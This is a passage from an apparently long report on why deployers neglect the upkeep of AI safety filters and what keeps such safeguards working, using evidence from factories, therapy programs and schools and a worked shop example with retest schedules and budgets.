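Suppose the household-goods shop has five engineers who spend 160 hours a week on new features and 40 on the chatbot's filters. Before a busy season, their manager moves all 40 hours to features. Each month of neglect adds ten hours a week of emergency work, such as fixing rules that block honest customers. After four months, the engineers are back to 160 hours a week on features. After six, they spend 140 hours on features and 60 on emergencies, and the filters still get no planned upkeep.

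Competitive pressure, which participants in NIST's workshops described, could start this cycle by raising the number of features the team has to ship.

The capability trap explains neglected false alarms better than neglected misses. A broken pump in a factory eventually reduces the output that managers measure, but a missed attack may create no work for the team, especially if the victim is an outsider. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 attacks a month and one miss in 100 leads to a complaint. A filter that declined like the one in the JailbreaksOverTime study would miss about 380 attacks in nine months, and the shop would receive about four complaints. The engineers could keep working on features, and their manager would see no drop in output.

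*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a related problem at a company where one officer handled AI governance largely alone and unnoticed. A 90-minute workshop made colleagues aware of the work and encouraged them to share it. But it did not create more capacity, and the officer kept final responsibility for compliance. Awareness of the work can't end a capability trap if nobody has spare time to do it.

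### When pay and promotion depend on output

Staff may neglect upkeep even when they have time for it, because their employer rewards something else. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analyze jobs with several tasks, some of which are hard to measure. Factory workers paid by the item may produce more but take worse care of their machines. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity.

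A simplified version of the model shows how this happens. An engineer spends f hours a week on features and u hours on upkeep. The personal cost of this work, in dollars a week above its lowest level, is:

C = ½(f − 32)² + ½(u − 8)² + ½(f − 32)(u − 8)

With a fixed salary, the engineer chooses the least tiring combination, 32 hours on features and 8 on upkeep. The last term in the formula means that extra work on features makes upkeep more tiring.

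Now the employer adds a bonus of $6 for each hour's worth of features. The engineer maximizes 6f − C. Setting the derivatives equal to zero gives:

(f − 32) + ½(u − 8) = 6

(u − 8) + ½(f − 32) = 0

Under the bonus, the employee's best choice is to spend 40 hours on features and 4 on upkeep. The bonus has halved the time spent on upkeep, even though everyone understands its value. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed salary can be the best contract even when part of the job is easy to measure. Another option is to give the measurable tasks to one employee and the rest to another, so that strong incentives for the first don't draw effort away from the other tasks.

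*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 126 workers at five firms in China that made products such as clocks and GPS devices. Workers could earn a quantity bonus worth about 40% of their base pay. The researchers secretly hired inspectors to check the quality of each worker's output, which the firms' managers could not do.

| Change under the bonus | Output | Defect rate |
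|---|---|---|
| All workers | +16.2% | +72.4% |
| Workers on a flat wage | +29.0% | +97.0% |
| Workers already paid by the piece | +3.7% | No significant change |

A bonus like this can still be worth paying if defects cost the factory little. Suppose 1% of items were defective before the bonus. For every 100 items the factory used to make, it would now make about 15 more good ones and one more defective one. That may be a good trade for a clock factory, but one more missed attack could do far more harm than 15 more routine customer replies do good.

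Earlier experiments with quantity bonuses mostly found little or no loss of quality. Hong and colleagues suggest this was because managers in those studies could observe quality even when they did not pay for it. In one earlier experiment, at one of the same factories, managers could check quality, and a quantity bonus did not reduce it. If the same is true of safeguards, measuring miss rates on fresh attacks and showing managers the results could help even without a new bonus.

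### Safeguards adopted for appearance

A company may also install a safeguard because customers, insurers or regulators expect one. Sociologists have argued since the 1970s that organizations adopt many policies mainly to look responsible. If a policy would interfere with daily work, managers can keep it on paper and let staff carry on as before, which sociologists call decoupling. The organization then has a reason to avoid careful inspection, since an inspector might discover that staff don't follow the policy.

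Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish this gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends, in which an organization follows its policy but does not achieve the policy's purpose. They consider the second gap more common and more consequential today. As organizations try to monitor work whose effects are unclear, they become more complex, keep launching reforms, and often divert resources from their main goals.

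Suppose the shop's policy requires a monthly filter test. If nobody runs the test, practice falls short of policy, and stricter enforcement would fix that. Stricter enforcement wouldn't help if an engineer already runs the test every month but always uses the same 500 old messages, because the shop would be following its policy and still not know whether the filter catches new attacks.

A gap between policy and practice doesn't prove that managers meant to deceive anyone. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (*Faking it or muddling through?*, 2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews. They found that firms under identical pressures separated policy from practice for different reasons. When parts of a firm responded without central coordination, the gap could be deliberate or unplanned.

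The same problem occurs in AI companies. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) notes that organizations largely agree on principles for AI ethics but struggle to put them into practice. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes a company whose governance team put substantial effort into training, workflows and templates for responsible AI, but staff outside the team largely ignored the templates. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns with a project, the data scientist immediately denied that there were any.

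This case is better evidence of ineffective governance than of deliberate pretense. The governance team was trying to change daily work, and staff often did not understand why the practices mattered to them. A customer who saw only the templates could still have been misled about how the company worked.

### When departures from procedure become normal

Staff may skip a step they know is important and later come to believe it is unnecessary. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in 1986, killing all seven astronauts. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies her idea to AI companies.

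Engineers had seen erosion in the seals of the space shuttle's rocket boosters for years, and each safe return seemed to confirm that the damage was acceptable. The night before Challenger's final launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. By then, the burden of proof had shifted to those who wanted to delay the flight. Those who approved the launch believed it was safe, so they were not knowingly accepting a danger.

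Barkett and colleagues identify four conditions that encourage such drift: pressure to produce, confidence based on past success, organizational divisions that keep information from decision-makers, and regulators who become too close to the companies they oversee. For example, before the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators had developed informal ways to handle routine faults without reporting or analyzing them.

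Past success is often weak evidence of safety. Suppose an engineer skips the filter test after each of ten model updates and nothing goes wrong. If each skipped test had a 1% chance of causing a visible failure, all ten updates would pass without one 90% of the time. If the chance were 5%, they would still do so 60% of the time. Ten updates without a visible failure therefore barely help to distinguish a small risk from one five times as large, and they are even weaker evidence about failures that nobody would notice.

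Barkett and colleagues argue that all four conditions exist at leading AI companies. They reason from analogy and published incidents, without measuring how often staff depart from procedure. They also acknowledge that they chose past disasters that had detailed records, so their cases can't show how often similar drift ends harmlessly. OpenAI's decisions to hold back a model and pause some training suggest that the burden of proof has not shifted completely, at least for releases. A company could still become careless about smaller decisions, such as whether to retest a filter.

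### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something different about what staff do and which remedies would work.

| Explanation | Sign to look for | Remedy likely to help | Remedy likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability trap | Emergency work grows as upkeep shrinks | Hours that output targets can't absorb | More pressure on staff |
| Skewed rewards | Upkeep slips even in quiet weeks | Rewards for upkeep, or a separate job for it | More hours under the same rewards |
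| Adoption for appearance | Complete documents but no meaningful tests | Outside tests of the safeguard | Outside checks of the documents |
| Normalized departures | Staff openly skip a step and think it safe | Outside comparison of practice with procedure | New rules without independent oversight |

A deployer could learn more about why upkeep is neglected by giving the team 20 extra hours a week for three months without adding any targets. If the capability trap is the main problem, staff should spend the time on upkeep, which they already wanted to do. If rewards are the problem, they will probably build more features. A team mainly concerned with appearances may improve its reports. If skipping a test has become normal, the engineers will keep skipping it because they see nothing to fix.

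The deployer should check records of the work without drawing attention to the trial. In the Chinese factories, an encouraging letter with no money attached raised productivity by 9%, so staff may temporarily do more upkeep if they know managers are interested in it.

The causes can also combine. For example, a capability trap can distort rewards if a company starts promoting the people who handle its emergencies. The company may then need to change its promotion criteria as well as provide more time for upkeep. Even without these problems, managers may neglect upkeep for financial reasons if outsiders bear most of the harm.

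Existing research does not establish which explanation is most common for AI safeguards. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies and found that awareness had grown but staff often lacked training and organizational support, which is consistent with several of the explanations. Of these studies, 106 used interviews and only two included controlled experiments, so there is little evidence about what would happen if companies changed staff time or rewards.

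### When neglect is a sound judgment

All these explanations assume that upkeep would have been worthwhile, but staff may neglect a safeguard because they correctly judge that it does little good. Most of the noisiest intrusion-detection rules Vermeer and colleagues studied never contributed to an investigation. Some of the guards Karne tested mainly caught requests the model would have refused anyway. Spending more to maintain such tools could take money from better ones.

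The table compares two hypothetical filters. Maintaining each filter costs $5,000 a month and lets it block 50 more attacks, but only one mostly blocks attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

| Per month | Filter that adds protection | Filter that duplicates refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Extra attacks blocked because of upkeep | 50 | 50 |
| Attacks the model would have refused anyway | 5 | 45 |
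| Harmful answers prevented | 45 | 5 |
| Harm prevented, at $200 an answer | $9,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost of upkeep | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Neglecting the first filter would be a mistake and neglecting the second would be sensible, but testing the filters alone would not distinguish them. To answer the objection, a deployer has to run maintained and unmaintained versions on the same recent traffic and count the harmful answers that only the maintained version prevents. The deployer also has to account for harm to outsiders and the problems false alarms cause.

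An AI safety filter may perform badly because it has been neglected, so its current performance is not enough to judge whether upkeep is worthwhile. Repenning and Sterman describe a similar mistake, in which total quality management, a set of methods for reducing defects, could be judged by its declining use. They cite studies in which companies seriously committed to it outperformed their competitors, even though it fell from the third most common business tool in 1993 to the 14th in 1999. However, well-managed companies may be more likely to make such a commitment, so these studies are weaker evidence than a trial that assigns upkeep at random.

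A trial also has to last long enough. If BP had judged the Lima program after six months, it would have seen maintenance costs up by 30% and might reasonably have canceled it. For a filter, the trial should cover at least one model update and continue until staff have cleared the old faults.

Managers' records can show whether they estimated the benefits of upkeep and compared them with the cost. A manager who did this and chose to stop upkeep may have been right. If nobody made an estimate, the neglect could still be harmless, but only by luck. Even a careful estimate needs repeating after each model update.

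## Which organizational features predict lasting effectiveness

Nearly every organization feels pressure to put urgent work first, yet some keep useful practices going for years while others drop them within months. Researchers in implementation science, the study of how organizations adopt and sustain research-backed practices, try to explain the difference. Their most informative follow-up studies cover drug treatment, school lessons and student health groups, and economists have run a similar study in weaving mills. None of these studies involved AI safeguards, so their findings apply by analogy.

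### Continuing a practice and continuing it well

Sustainment means continuing to deliver a practice, in working form, after the initial support for it ends. Many studies measure only whether the practice continues. If the household-goods shop still runs its filter after three years, the filter would count as sustained in such a study, even if nobody has adjusted it or read its flags since the first summer.

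*The dynamic sustainability framework* (Chambers, Glasgow and Stange, 2013) distinguishes the continued use of a practice from its ability to keep delivering the intended benefits. Researchers also measure fidelity, or how closely staff follow the practice's original design. A clinic that still offers a therapy but skips half the sessions has continued it with low fidelity.

Early research rarely made these distinctions. *The sustainability of new programs and innovations* (Stirman, Kimberly and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 125 studies of what happened to health and education programs after their launch. About two-thirds of the studies did not define sustainability. Researchers relied on self-report questionnaires in 43% of the studies, nearly all written for that one study, and assessed fidelity in only 19%. Self-reports can be biased, because a manager who says a program is still running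 may want it to look successful.

Stricter methods gave less favorable results. Few studies with independent observers found high rates of continuation. Those that rated individual providers found that fewer than half were still working with high skill or fidelity. Organizations usually kept some parts of a program and dropped others.

Of 56 studies that tracked how fully organizations delivered a program after the initial support ended, 19 found a decrease, 17 found an increase, three found little change, and 17 found different trends for different parts of the program.

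Stirman and colleagues sorted the influences on sustainment into four groups: the practice itself, the organization's context, its capacity (such as staff and money), and processes such as training and collaboration. Of 30 studies with statistical analyses, 15 linked sustainment to capacity, 14 to context, 11 to the practice and eight to processes. These counts don't measure importance, because they also depend on how many studies examined each influence. For example, only two studies linked sustainment to evaluation and feedback, possibly because few looked for such a link.

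### How long programs last

Researchers have followed the Adolescent Community Reinforcement Approach (A-CRA) unusually closely. This therapy helps young people with drug or alcohol problems replace substance use with rewarding social activities. A US federal agency gave treatment organizations training, coaching, and about $300,000 a year for three years to adopt it.

Hunter, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Associations between implementation characteristics and evidence-based practice sustainment*, asked staff at 68 of these organizations whether they still delivered the therapy. Dopp, Bongard and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal progress toward sustainment*, repeated the study with 66 organizations from a later round of grants.

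| Months since funding ended | 2015 study: organizations observed | 2015 study: still delivering | 2025 study: organizations observed | 2025 study: still delivering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | 68 | 87% | 66 | 71% |
| 1–12 | 42 | 64% | 47 | 64% |
| 13–24 | 10 | 64% | 36 | 53% |
| 25–36 | 6 | 43% | 30 | 39% |
| 37–48 | 1 | 43% | 21 | 39% |
| 49–57 | – | – | 7 | 33% |

The organizations had lost their funding at different times, so the researchers could not simply count how many were still delivering the therapy after five years. They estimated this by multiplying together the shares that survived each period. For the 2025 study, the calculation is:

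47/66 × 42/47 × 30/36 × 22/30 × 21/21 × 6/7 = 33%

The last step depends on only seven organizations, one of which stopped. The estimate would have stayed at 39% if none had stopped and fallen to 28% if two had. The reported margin of error is 19% to 48%. The later figures from the 2015 study are even less certain because they depend on six organizations and then one.

Dopp and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' rates of decline. They concluded that ten years of research on sustainment may not have produced measurable improvement. By the time funding ended or soon after, 29% of the later group had stopped, compared with 13% of the earlier one. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those ten years, because the later grants went to state agencies, which were also supposed to build statewide support for the therapy.

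A school program lasted about as long. Combs, Drewelow and colleagues (2022), in *Sustainment of an Evidence-Based, Behavioral Health Curriculum in Schools*, followed 158 school districts that had received three years of free training, materials and advice for teaching drug-prevention lessons. Two years after this support ended, 51% of the districts still taught the lessons in at least one school. Among individual schools, 41% still taught them, including 11% that had cut back. A company could similarly overstate its maintenance by reporting that it still tests its filters when it tests only one of several.

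### What survives inside a continuing program

*Predicting evidence-based treatment sustainment* (Hunter, Han and colleagues, 2017) provides the best evidence on quality. It scored 78 of the organizations from the first round of A-CRA grants on ten core elements of the therapy, such as whether a certified supervisor was on staff and how many sessions clients received. On average, organizations kept about half of the elements.

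| Element | Organizations that stopped within a year | Organizations that continued longer |
|---|---|---|
| Certified supervisor on staff | 61% | 92% |
| Clinicians with certification | 22% | 49% |
| Young clients who received the therapy | 20% | 58% |
| Supervision at least every two weeks | 71% | 45% |
| Review and feedback on sessions (0 to 4) | 2.7 | 1.7 |

The organizations that lasted had more trained staff but supervised them less closely. Close supervision takes up the time of expensive employees, so relaxing it may have made the therapy easier to afford. With only about 40 organizations in each group, some of these differences could also be due to chance. A company might similarly keep a trained engineer in charge of its filter for years but stop rechecking its reviewers' decisions.

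Stable funding and the number of certified clinicians predicted both whether an organization continued the therapy and how well it did so. Some other features predicted only one of these. Organizations whose staff found the therapy complicated were more likely to stop in the 2015 study, but complexity had no clear relationship with quality in the 2017 study. Community partnerships and organizational capacity predicted quality in the 2017 study, though they had not predicted continuation. Organizations whose staff found the therapy easy to put into practice kept more of its elements.

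In the school program, 67% of the continuing districts said their schools taught all the core lessons, and 94% said only trained teachers taught them. Many of these answers may have been guesses, because only 30% of the districts monitored whether teachers followed the program.

### Trained staff and stable supervisors

Having enough trained people is the most consistent predictor in the A-CRA studies. In the 2025 study, organizations that continued had an average of 2.5 certified clinicians when funding ended, while those that stopped had just under one. In the 2015 study, the averages were 2.4 and 1.4. In the researchers' models, each additional certified clinician cut the odds of stopping in a given month by 52% in the later group and 59% in the earlier one.

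Plans to drop the therapy may explain part of this relationship, because an organization with such plans had little reason to replace clinicians who left. But the interviews suggest that losing staff also caused programs to end. At one organization, all the clinicians trained under the grant left, and nobody who remained could train their successors.

Losing a supervisor seems to do more damage than losing a clinician. In the 2017 study, higher supervisor turnover predicted lower quality. An organization that lost all its supervisors in six months would score about 1.2 points out of 10 lower than one that lost none. Clinician turnover had no clear effect. Hunter and colleagues think this is because supervisors had learned to train and certify new clinicians themselves.

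Having a second trained person makes a shop less likely to lose the ability to maintain its filter. Suppose that each employee who can maintain it has a 20% chance of leaving in any year. If there is only one such employee, there is a 67% chance that this person leaves within five years, and then nobody can train a replacement. If there are two, and whenever one leaves the other trains a replacement in three months, the chance that both are gone at once at some point in the five years is only about 11%. This assumes that they leave independently, but a round of layoffs could easily remove both.

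Larger organizations can more easily afford this kind of cover, which may be one reason hospitals in multihospital systems check their AI more often than independent hospitals do.

### Opinions, senior support and money

In the A-CRA studies, staff rated the therapy's funding and success after the grants had ended. Staff at organizations that had already stopped the therapy may have remembered its problems more clearly and given lower ratings. Combs and colleagues avoided this bias by using ratings from the years when schools still had support.

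Districts were more likely to continue if teachers had found the lessons easy, useful and suited to their school. Each additional point in the teachers' rating, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds of continuing by 3.5, and each additional point for support from administrators multiplied them by 2.65. But districts rarely differed by a whole point. The average teacher rating was 3.9 in districts that continued and 3.8 in those that stopped. A more typical difference of 0.4 points in the teacher rating would multiply the odds by about 1.6.

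Districts where teachers had delivered the lessons well were not clearly more likely to continue. A one-point higher quality score multiplied the odds by 1.19, but the margin of error ran from 0.48 to 2.97, so the study could have missed a substantial effect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that organizations will keep maintaining a filter just because it is accurate.

When schools stopped using a program, the main reasons they gave were competing demands on time (17%), teacher turnover (17%), weak administrator support or administrator turnover (16%) and preference for another program (16%). Only 3% gave a lack of money for materials or training as the main reason, and none gave the burden of monitoring.

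Funding mattered more for A-CRA than for the school project, perhaps because therapy requires clinicians' salaries, whereas schools already employed the teachers. The school project had also trained local instructors so that districts would not need to hire outside ones. The cost of maintaining an AI safeguard also depends on the task. An engineer can rerun an automatic test at little expense, but a review queue needs paid reviewers every day.

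Organizations with stronger strategic planning and program evaluation were more likely to continue in the 2025 A-CRA study but not in the 2015 one. The difference between the two results was not statistically significant.

### Whether more help at the start makes a practice last

These studies compare organizations that differed in many ways, so they can't show that changing one feature would make a practice last. In *Predictors of the sustainability for an evidence-based eating disorder prevention program*, Bearman, Rohde and colleagues (2024) instead randomly assigned 63 colleges to three levels of help with a program in which trained students lead discussion groups to prevent eating disorders.

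Every college received two days of training, which included teaching supervisors how to train future leaders. Two-thirds of the colleges also received a half-day planning workshop, and half of those were offered monthly calls with an expert for a year. The table shows how many of the 21 colleges in each group did each activity during the following two years.

| | Training only | Training and workshop | Training, workshop and calls |
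|---|---|---|---|
| Ran at least one group | 8 | 6 | 11 |
| Trained new student leaders | 11 | 6 | 12 |
| Trained new supervisors | 4 | 3 | 8 |

The colleges with the most help did slightly better on every measure, but none of the differences was statistically significant. About 52% of them ran groups, compared with 33% of the others. By a rough calculation, the true difference could be anything from 7 percentage points in favor of less help to 45 in favor of more. The COVID-19 pandemic also disrupted the program, and 17% of the colleges ran no groups even in the first year. The trial therefore gives no firm evidence on whether the calls helped.

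Colleges' first-year activities better predicted whether they would continue. The researchers counted 11 activities, such as recruiting students, running groups and training new leaders. Each additional activity was associated with 53% higher odds of running groups later. Completing few activities is therefore a useful warning sign, but pressing a reluctant college to complete more might achieve little, because colleges that were more committed from the start may have done more in both periods.

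### Management practices in Indian factories

The clearest evidence that early help can have lasting effects comes from textile factories near Mumbai. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018), in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, ran an experiment in 28 plants belonging to 17 family-owned firms, averaging about 270 employees per firm. They scored each plant by the share of 38 standard management practices it used, such as monitoring quality defects daily.

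Before the experiment, many plants collected information without using it. In the group that later received the most help, 93% of plants recorded quality defects, but only 29% monitored the records daily or by type of defect, and none had a standard system for acting on them. A company that logs its filter's decisions but never reads the logs has the same problem.

The researchers randomly assigned the firms to a treatment or control group. Consultants spent a month assessing plants in both groups and recommending changes. They then spent four months helping only the treatment plants put the recommendations into practice. The researchers returned in 2017.

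| Average management score | Before (2008) | After (2011) | 2017 | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations and four months of help | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 40% |
| Recommendations only | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 66% |

The average treatment plant adopted about 13 of the 38 practices, later dropped about six and added about one. Every treatment plant improved at first and later declined. But the decline was smaller than the researchers and consultants had expected, and the treatment plants were still much better managed than the control plants.

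Four months of practical help put one group ahead of another that received only a list of recommendations, and the difference was still visible years later. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the gap barely changed, from 20.6 percentage points in 2011 to 19.7 in 2017. The average scores suggest that it narrowed more, from 23 points to 17 after adjusting for where each group started.

The benefits of the better practices also seem to have lasted. The researchers had originally estimated that the practices raised profits by about $325,000 a year per plant. By 2017, labor productivity was an estimated 35% higher in the treatment firms than in the control firms, though the researchers lacked recent output data and inferred this from the number of looms per employee.

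Treatment firms also copied many of the practices to plants where the consultants had not worked, and by 2017 those plants scored about the same as the ones the consultants had helped. Few practices spread between firms in the study. A deployer with several products might therefore be able to establish good upkeep in one team and have the others copy it.

### Which factory practices lasted

The researchers asked directors and plant managers why they had stopped using each practice. A change of plant manager was the most common reason in the treatment plants, accounting for nearly four of the six practices that the average plant dropped. Another was that directors had become busier, often with the family's other businesses. The belief that a practice did more harm than good came third, according to the World Bank's *The Toyota way or Entropy?*

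These are people's own explanations, and a new manager is easy to blame. A statistical comparison gives them some support. Practices declined more in treatment plants with a new manager, but new managers made no clear difference in control plants. Plants were also more likely to drop practices that had been uncommon in the industry before the experiment. With only 17 firms, all of these patterns could partly reflect chance.

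Plants were most likely to stop displaying written procedures and doing tasks that needed managers' daily attention, such as meetings about quality defects. No plant that adopted any of 14 other practices later dropped it.

Preventive maintenance was among the practices that lasted best, which seems to contradict the capability trap, in which organizations cut preventive work first. One explanation is that a broken loom stops producing cloth immediately, so managers can see what maintenance is worth. The plants also tended to keep daily checks on machine downtime, while many gave up daily checks on defects. Maintaining an AI filter is more like checking for defects, because the chatbot keeps answering customers even when the filter misses an attack.

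### Practices that are supposed to change

Fidelity measures use a practice's original form as the standard, but that form may not stay the best version. Chambers and colleagues reject the common assumptions that a practice will bring smaller benefits in ordinary clinics than in controlled trials ("voltage drop") and that any departure from the original instructions will reduce the benefit ("program drift").

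They argue that trials cover a narrow range of patients and settings, so researchers can't perfect a practice before ordinary organizations use it. Staff, patients, budgets and regulations then keep changing, and a practice that suited a clinic last year may not suit it now. Their dynamic sustainability framework treats sustainment as the work of keeping the practice, the organization and the wider system suited to one another. It has seven principles:

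- Organizations should not expect a practice to be in its best form before they start using it.
- They can keep improving it through use.
- They should track its results with measures that are practical and matter to the people it serves.
- Its benefits don't have to shrink in ordinary use.
- It is more likely to last if it fits its setting.
- Organizations should make learning a central value.
- The people it affects should stay involved throughout.

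The flu vaccine is one of their examples. Its makers revise it as the virus changes, so a clinic that gave patients a ten-year-old version exactly as it was first given would have perfect fidelity but offer poor protection. An AI filter has the same problem. In the JailbreaksOverTime study, only the unchanged filter got worse.

However, staff can call almost any shortcut an adaptation. Exclusions in intrusion-detection rules, for example, adapt the rules to their setting, but some leave gaps that attackers can use. Chambers and colleagues want organizations to monitor changes and guide them with evidence, which works only if somebody measures the right result. Suppose the shop raises its filter's threshold and complaints about blocked messages fall by half, but the filter now misses 25% of fresh attacks instead of 10%. If the shop tracked only complaints, it would conclude that the change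 had improved the filter.

Chambers and colleagues present the framework as a proposal for other researchers to test. Existing evidence only partly supports it. Delivery increased in 17 of the studies that Stirman and colleagues reviewed, so decline is not inevitable. But none of the treatment plants in India showed the continuous improvement that Chambers and colleagues hope for.

In *When is AI “just another innovation”?*, Nilsen, Hald and Neher (2026) say they think implementation science fits health care AI fairly well when the tool is fixed, such as an image classifier that stays the same after installation. It fits less well when a system learns from new data, is updated by its vendor, or produces open-ended answers. Even a fixed tool can become less accurate if the patients or records change. Nilsen and colleagues therefore recommend treating AI implementation as continuing work rather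 than a project with an end date. Their analysis is conceptual, so it doesn't show which organizations do this work well.

The analogy is limited because a filter can become less effective even if the deployer runs it every day, whereas a school can sustain a set of lessons by continuing to teach them. Features that help an organization notice and respond to change may therefore matter more for AI safeguards than they did in the studies of therapy and teaching.

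### Predictors for AI safeguards

No published study appears to have tested these predictors on AI safeguards. The closest evidence comes mostly from one-time interviews and surveys. In *Understanding AI adoption in healthcare organisations*, participants linked reliable performance to an organization's ability to monitor AI and manage its data. Nurses interviewed for *Barriers and Enablers for Sustaining Nurse-Led Use of Clinical Decision Support Tools* said stable staffing, dedicated resources and continuing training were important for keeping these tools in use. These opinions agree with the follow-ups in other fields, but they don't show that the features work.

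*When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) shows that companies using AI coding tools differ enough to be compared. Of 50 people surveyed, 24 reported clear guidelines for using these tools, while 23 reported only informal arrangements or no monitoring. Nobody has followed such companies to see which group catches more faulty code after two years. Deng and colleagues call for more long-term research on responsible AI in companies.

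A useful study would record each deployer's features when it installed a safeguard and test the safeguard on fresh attacks two years later. If safeguards still worked well at 50% of deployers with two trained maintainers and 30% of those with one, researchers would need about 93 deployers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two groups together would be roughly three times the size of the college experiment. Researchers would also have to consider that deployers with two maintainers may be richer or more careful in other ways.

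Until such a study exists, deployers can use the predictors below as a checklist. The strength ratings refer to the original settings, so the evidence for AI safeguards is weaker in every case.

| Predictor | Evidence | Strength | Likely counterpart for AI safeguards | How to observe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical help at the start | Large lasting effect in the Indian experiment; unclear result in the college experiment | Moderate | Specialists work alongside the team until it can test and tune the filter alone | Watch the team complete a full retest without help |
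| Enough trained staff | Both A-CRA groups; staff turnover in schools | Moderate | At least two people can test and adjust the filter | Ask each to do it separately on a copy |
| Stable managers and supervisors | Indian factories; quality of A-CRA | Moderate | Upkeep continues when the person in charge leaves | Compare the dates of tests before and after the last departure |
| Senior attention | Administrators' support in schools; directors' time in India | Moderate | An executive follows the filter's results and acts on them | Look for decisions that followed a poor result |
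| Stable funding | Both A-CRA groups; few schools blamed money | Moderate for staff-heavy work, weak otherwise | The regular budget covers reviewers and testing | Check the budget for the year after the launch project ends |
| Ease and fit | Low complexity for continuation in both A-CRA groups; ease of putting A-CRA into practice for quality; teachers' ratings in schools | Moderate | Tests and fixes fit into normal working hours | Time a routine test and ask staff what they skip |
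| A completed launch | First-year activities in colleges | Weak to moderate | Every product has a connected, tested filter and a staffed queue before the launch team leaves | Send a marked message through each product |
| Visible benefits | Lasting factory practices; perceived success in the later A-CRA group | Weak to moderate | Staff can see which harmful answers the upkeep prevented | Ask for the latest comparison of maintained and unmaintained filters |
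| Common practice elsewhere | Indian factories | Weak | Similar companies do the same upkeep | Ask vendors and peers how often they retest |
| Planning and evaluation | Later A-CRA group but not the earlier one | Weak for continuation | The team schedules tests on fresh attacks and uses the results | Look for dated results and the changes that followed |

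## Arranging upkeep so that it continues

A deployer can build the predictors of lasting practice into its routine by listing the safeguards, naming an owner, deciding which events require a retest, paying for upkeep as part of the purchase, and recording every change. No study has tested the whole procedure on AI safeguards, so the evidence for each step comes from individual cases and other fields. The costs below are invented for the household-goods shop and assume staff time costs $60 an hour.

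### List every safeguard and what it covers

The list should show which products each safeguard covers, where it has gaps and what it depends on.

| Safeguard | Covers | Known gaps | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Website chat, email | Voice, ends of long emails | Vendor's classifier |
| Output filter | Website chat | Email, voice | Vendor's classifier |
| Refund-fraud monitor | Online orders | Phone orders | Order database |
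| Review queue | Flags from both filters | Nights and weekends | Two reviewers |

Both filters use the same classifier here, so one bad update would weaken both. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written for banks, recommends looking for shared dependencies like this one. It also describes a comprehensive inventory of models as common industry practice. That doesn't prove inventories work, but staff are unlikely to test a safeguard or channel that nobody has listed. Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed one case because it left out a group of transcripts.

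The shop might need two days to make the list ($960) and an hour a month to update it ($720 a year). The list becomes wrong when a team launches a product without telling anyone. The owner can catch this by comparing the list with the model developer's invoices, since every product that uses the model adds to the bill.

### Name an owner and a deputy

The owner needs hours that can't be diverted to feature work when deadlines approach. Half a day a week for the owner and an hour a week for a deputy would cost the shop about $15,000 a year. The evidence for this step is moderate. In several of the follow-up studies, practices were more likely to last where staff were trained and supervisors stayed, but nobody assigned these conditions at random.

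Naming an accountable person achieves little by itself, since many hospitals have one but do no regular monitoring. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organizational chart is not evidence of oversight. Better evidence is a named reviewer with the authority to act, a defined trigger for stepping in, and a record of what happened when the system went wrong.

Upkeep usually lapses when urgent work takes up the hours reserved for it. The owner should log the hours spent on upkeep, so that a month with none is as visible as a missed deadline. Upkeep is also at risk if the deputy has never run a test, which the organization can fix by having the deputy run every fourth test alone.

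Owners may also judge their own work too leniently. The Federal Reserve recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get things changed. A small organization can't afford a separate team for this, but it can ask one of the owner's colleagues to choose the test messages.

### Decide which events force a retest

| Event | Test | Deadline |
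|---|---|---|
| Model or filter update | Fixed set of labeled messages | Before the update goes live |
| New product or channel | Marked message, then the fixed set | Before launch |
| Changed policy | Fixed set, relabeled under the new policy | Before the policy takes effect |
| Incident | The message that got through, and variations on it | Two working days |
| Elapsed time | Fresh attacks and recent harmless messages | The interval from the retuning formula, or a year if that is shorter |

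Testing after updates has the strongest support, because researchers have measured how often real updates disturb detectors. The evidence for testing after policy changes comes from individual failures, such as the Mayo Clinic alert that staff began dismissing when the masking rules changed. The yearly limit is a precaution, since the formula may give a very long interval based on outdated estimates.

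If a full retest takes eight hours and the shop has ten such events a year, retesting uses 80 of the owner's 200 hours. If the vendor updated its classifier every week, the owner wouldn't have time for a full retest after each update, and staff soon start ignoring a rule they can't keep up with. In that case, the shop could run the fixed set automatically after every update and collect fresh attacks only when the score changes or the scheduled test is due.

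The main danger is that the owner never hears about a change. Engineers can set up the release software to block any of the shop's own changes that lack a test result. The shop can check for a developer's unannounced updates by running the fixed test set every night. With quarterly tests alone, such an update would go unnoticed for about six weeks on average.

### Pay for upkeep as part of the purchase

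Suppose the filter costs $20,000 a year and the shop signs for three years. Upkeep adds $15,000 a year in staff time and perhaps $3,000 a year for outside testers. The purchase request should be for the full $114,000, not just the $60,000 for the filter. If the filter wouldn't prevent $114,000 of harm in three years, the shop should look for something simpler.

If a manager approves only the $60,000, upkeep has to compete with new features every quarter. The evidence for stable funding is stronger for work that needs daily staff time, such as reviewing flags, than for tests that an engineer can automate.

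Cost cutting can still threaten an upkeep budget, as it did at DuPont. One protection is to show the manager who renews the license the year's test results and upkeep hours beforehand, so that the manager at least knows what the shop is paying for.

### Record every change and its reason

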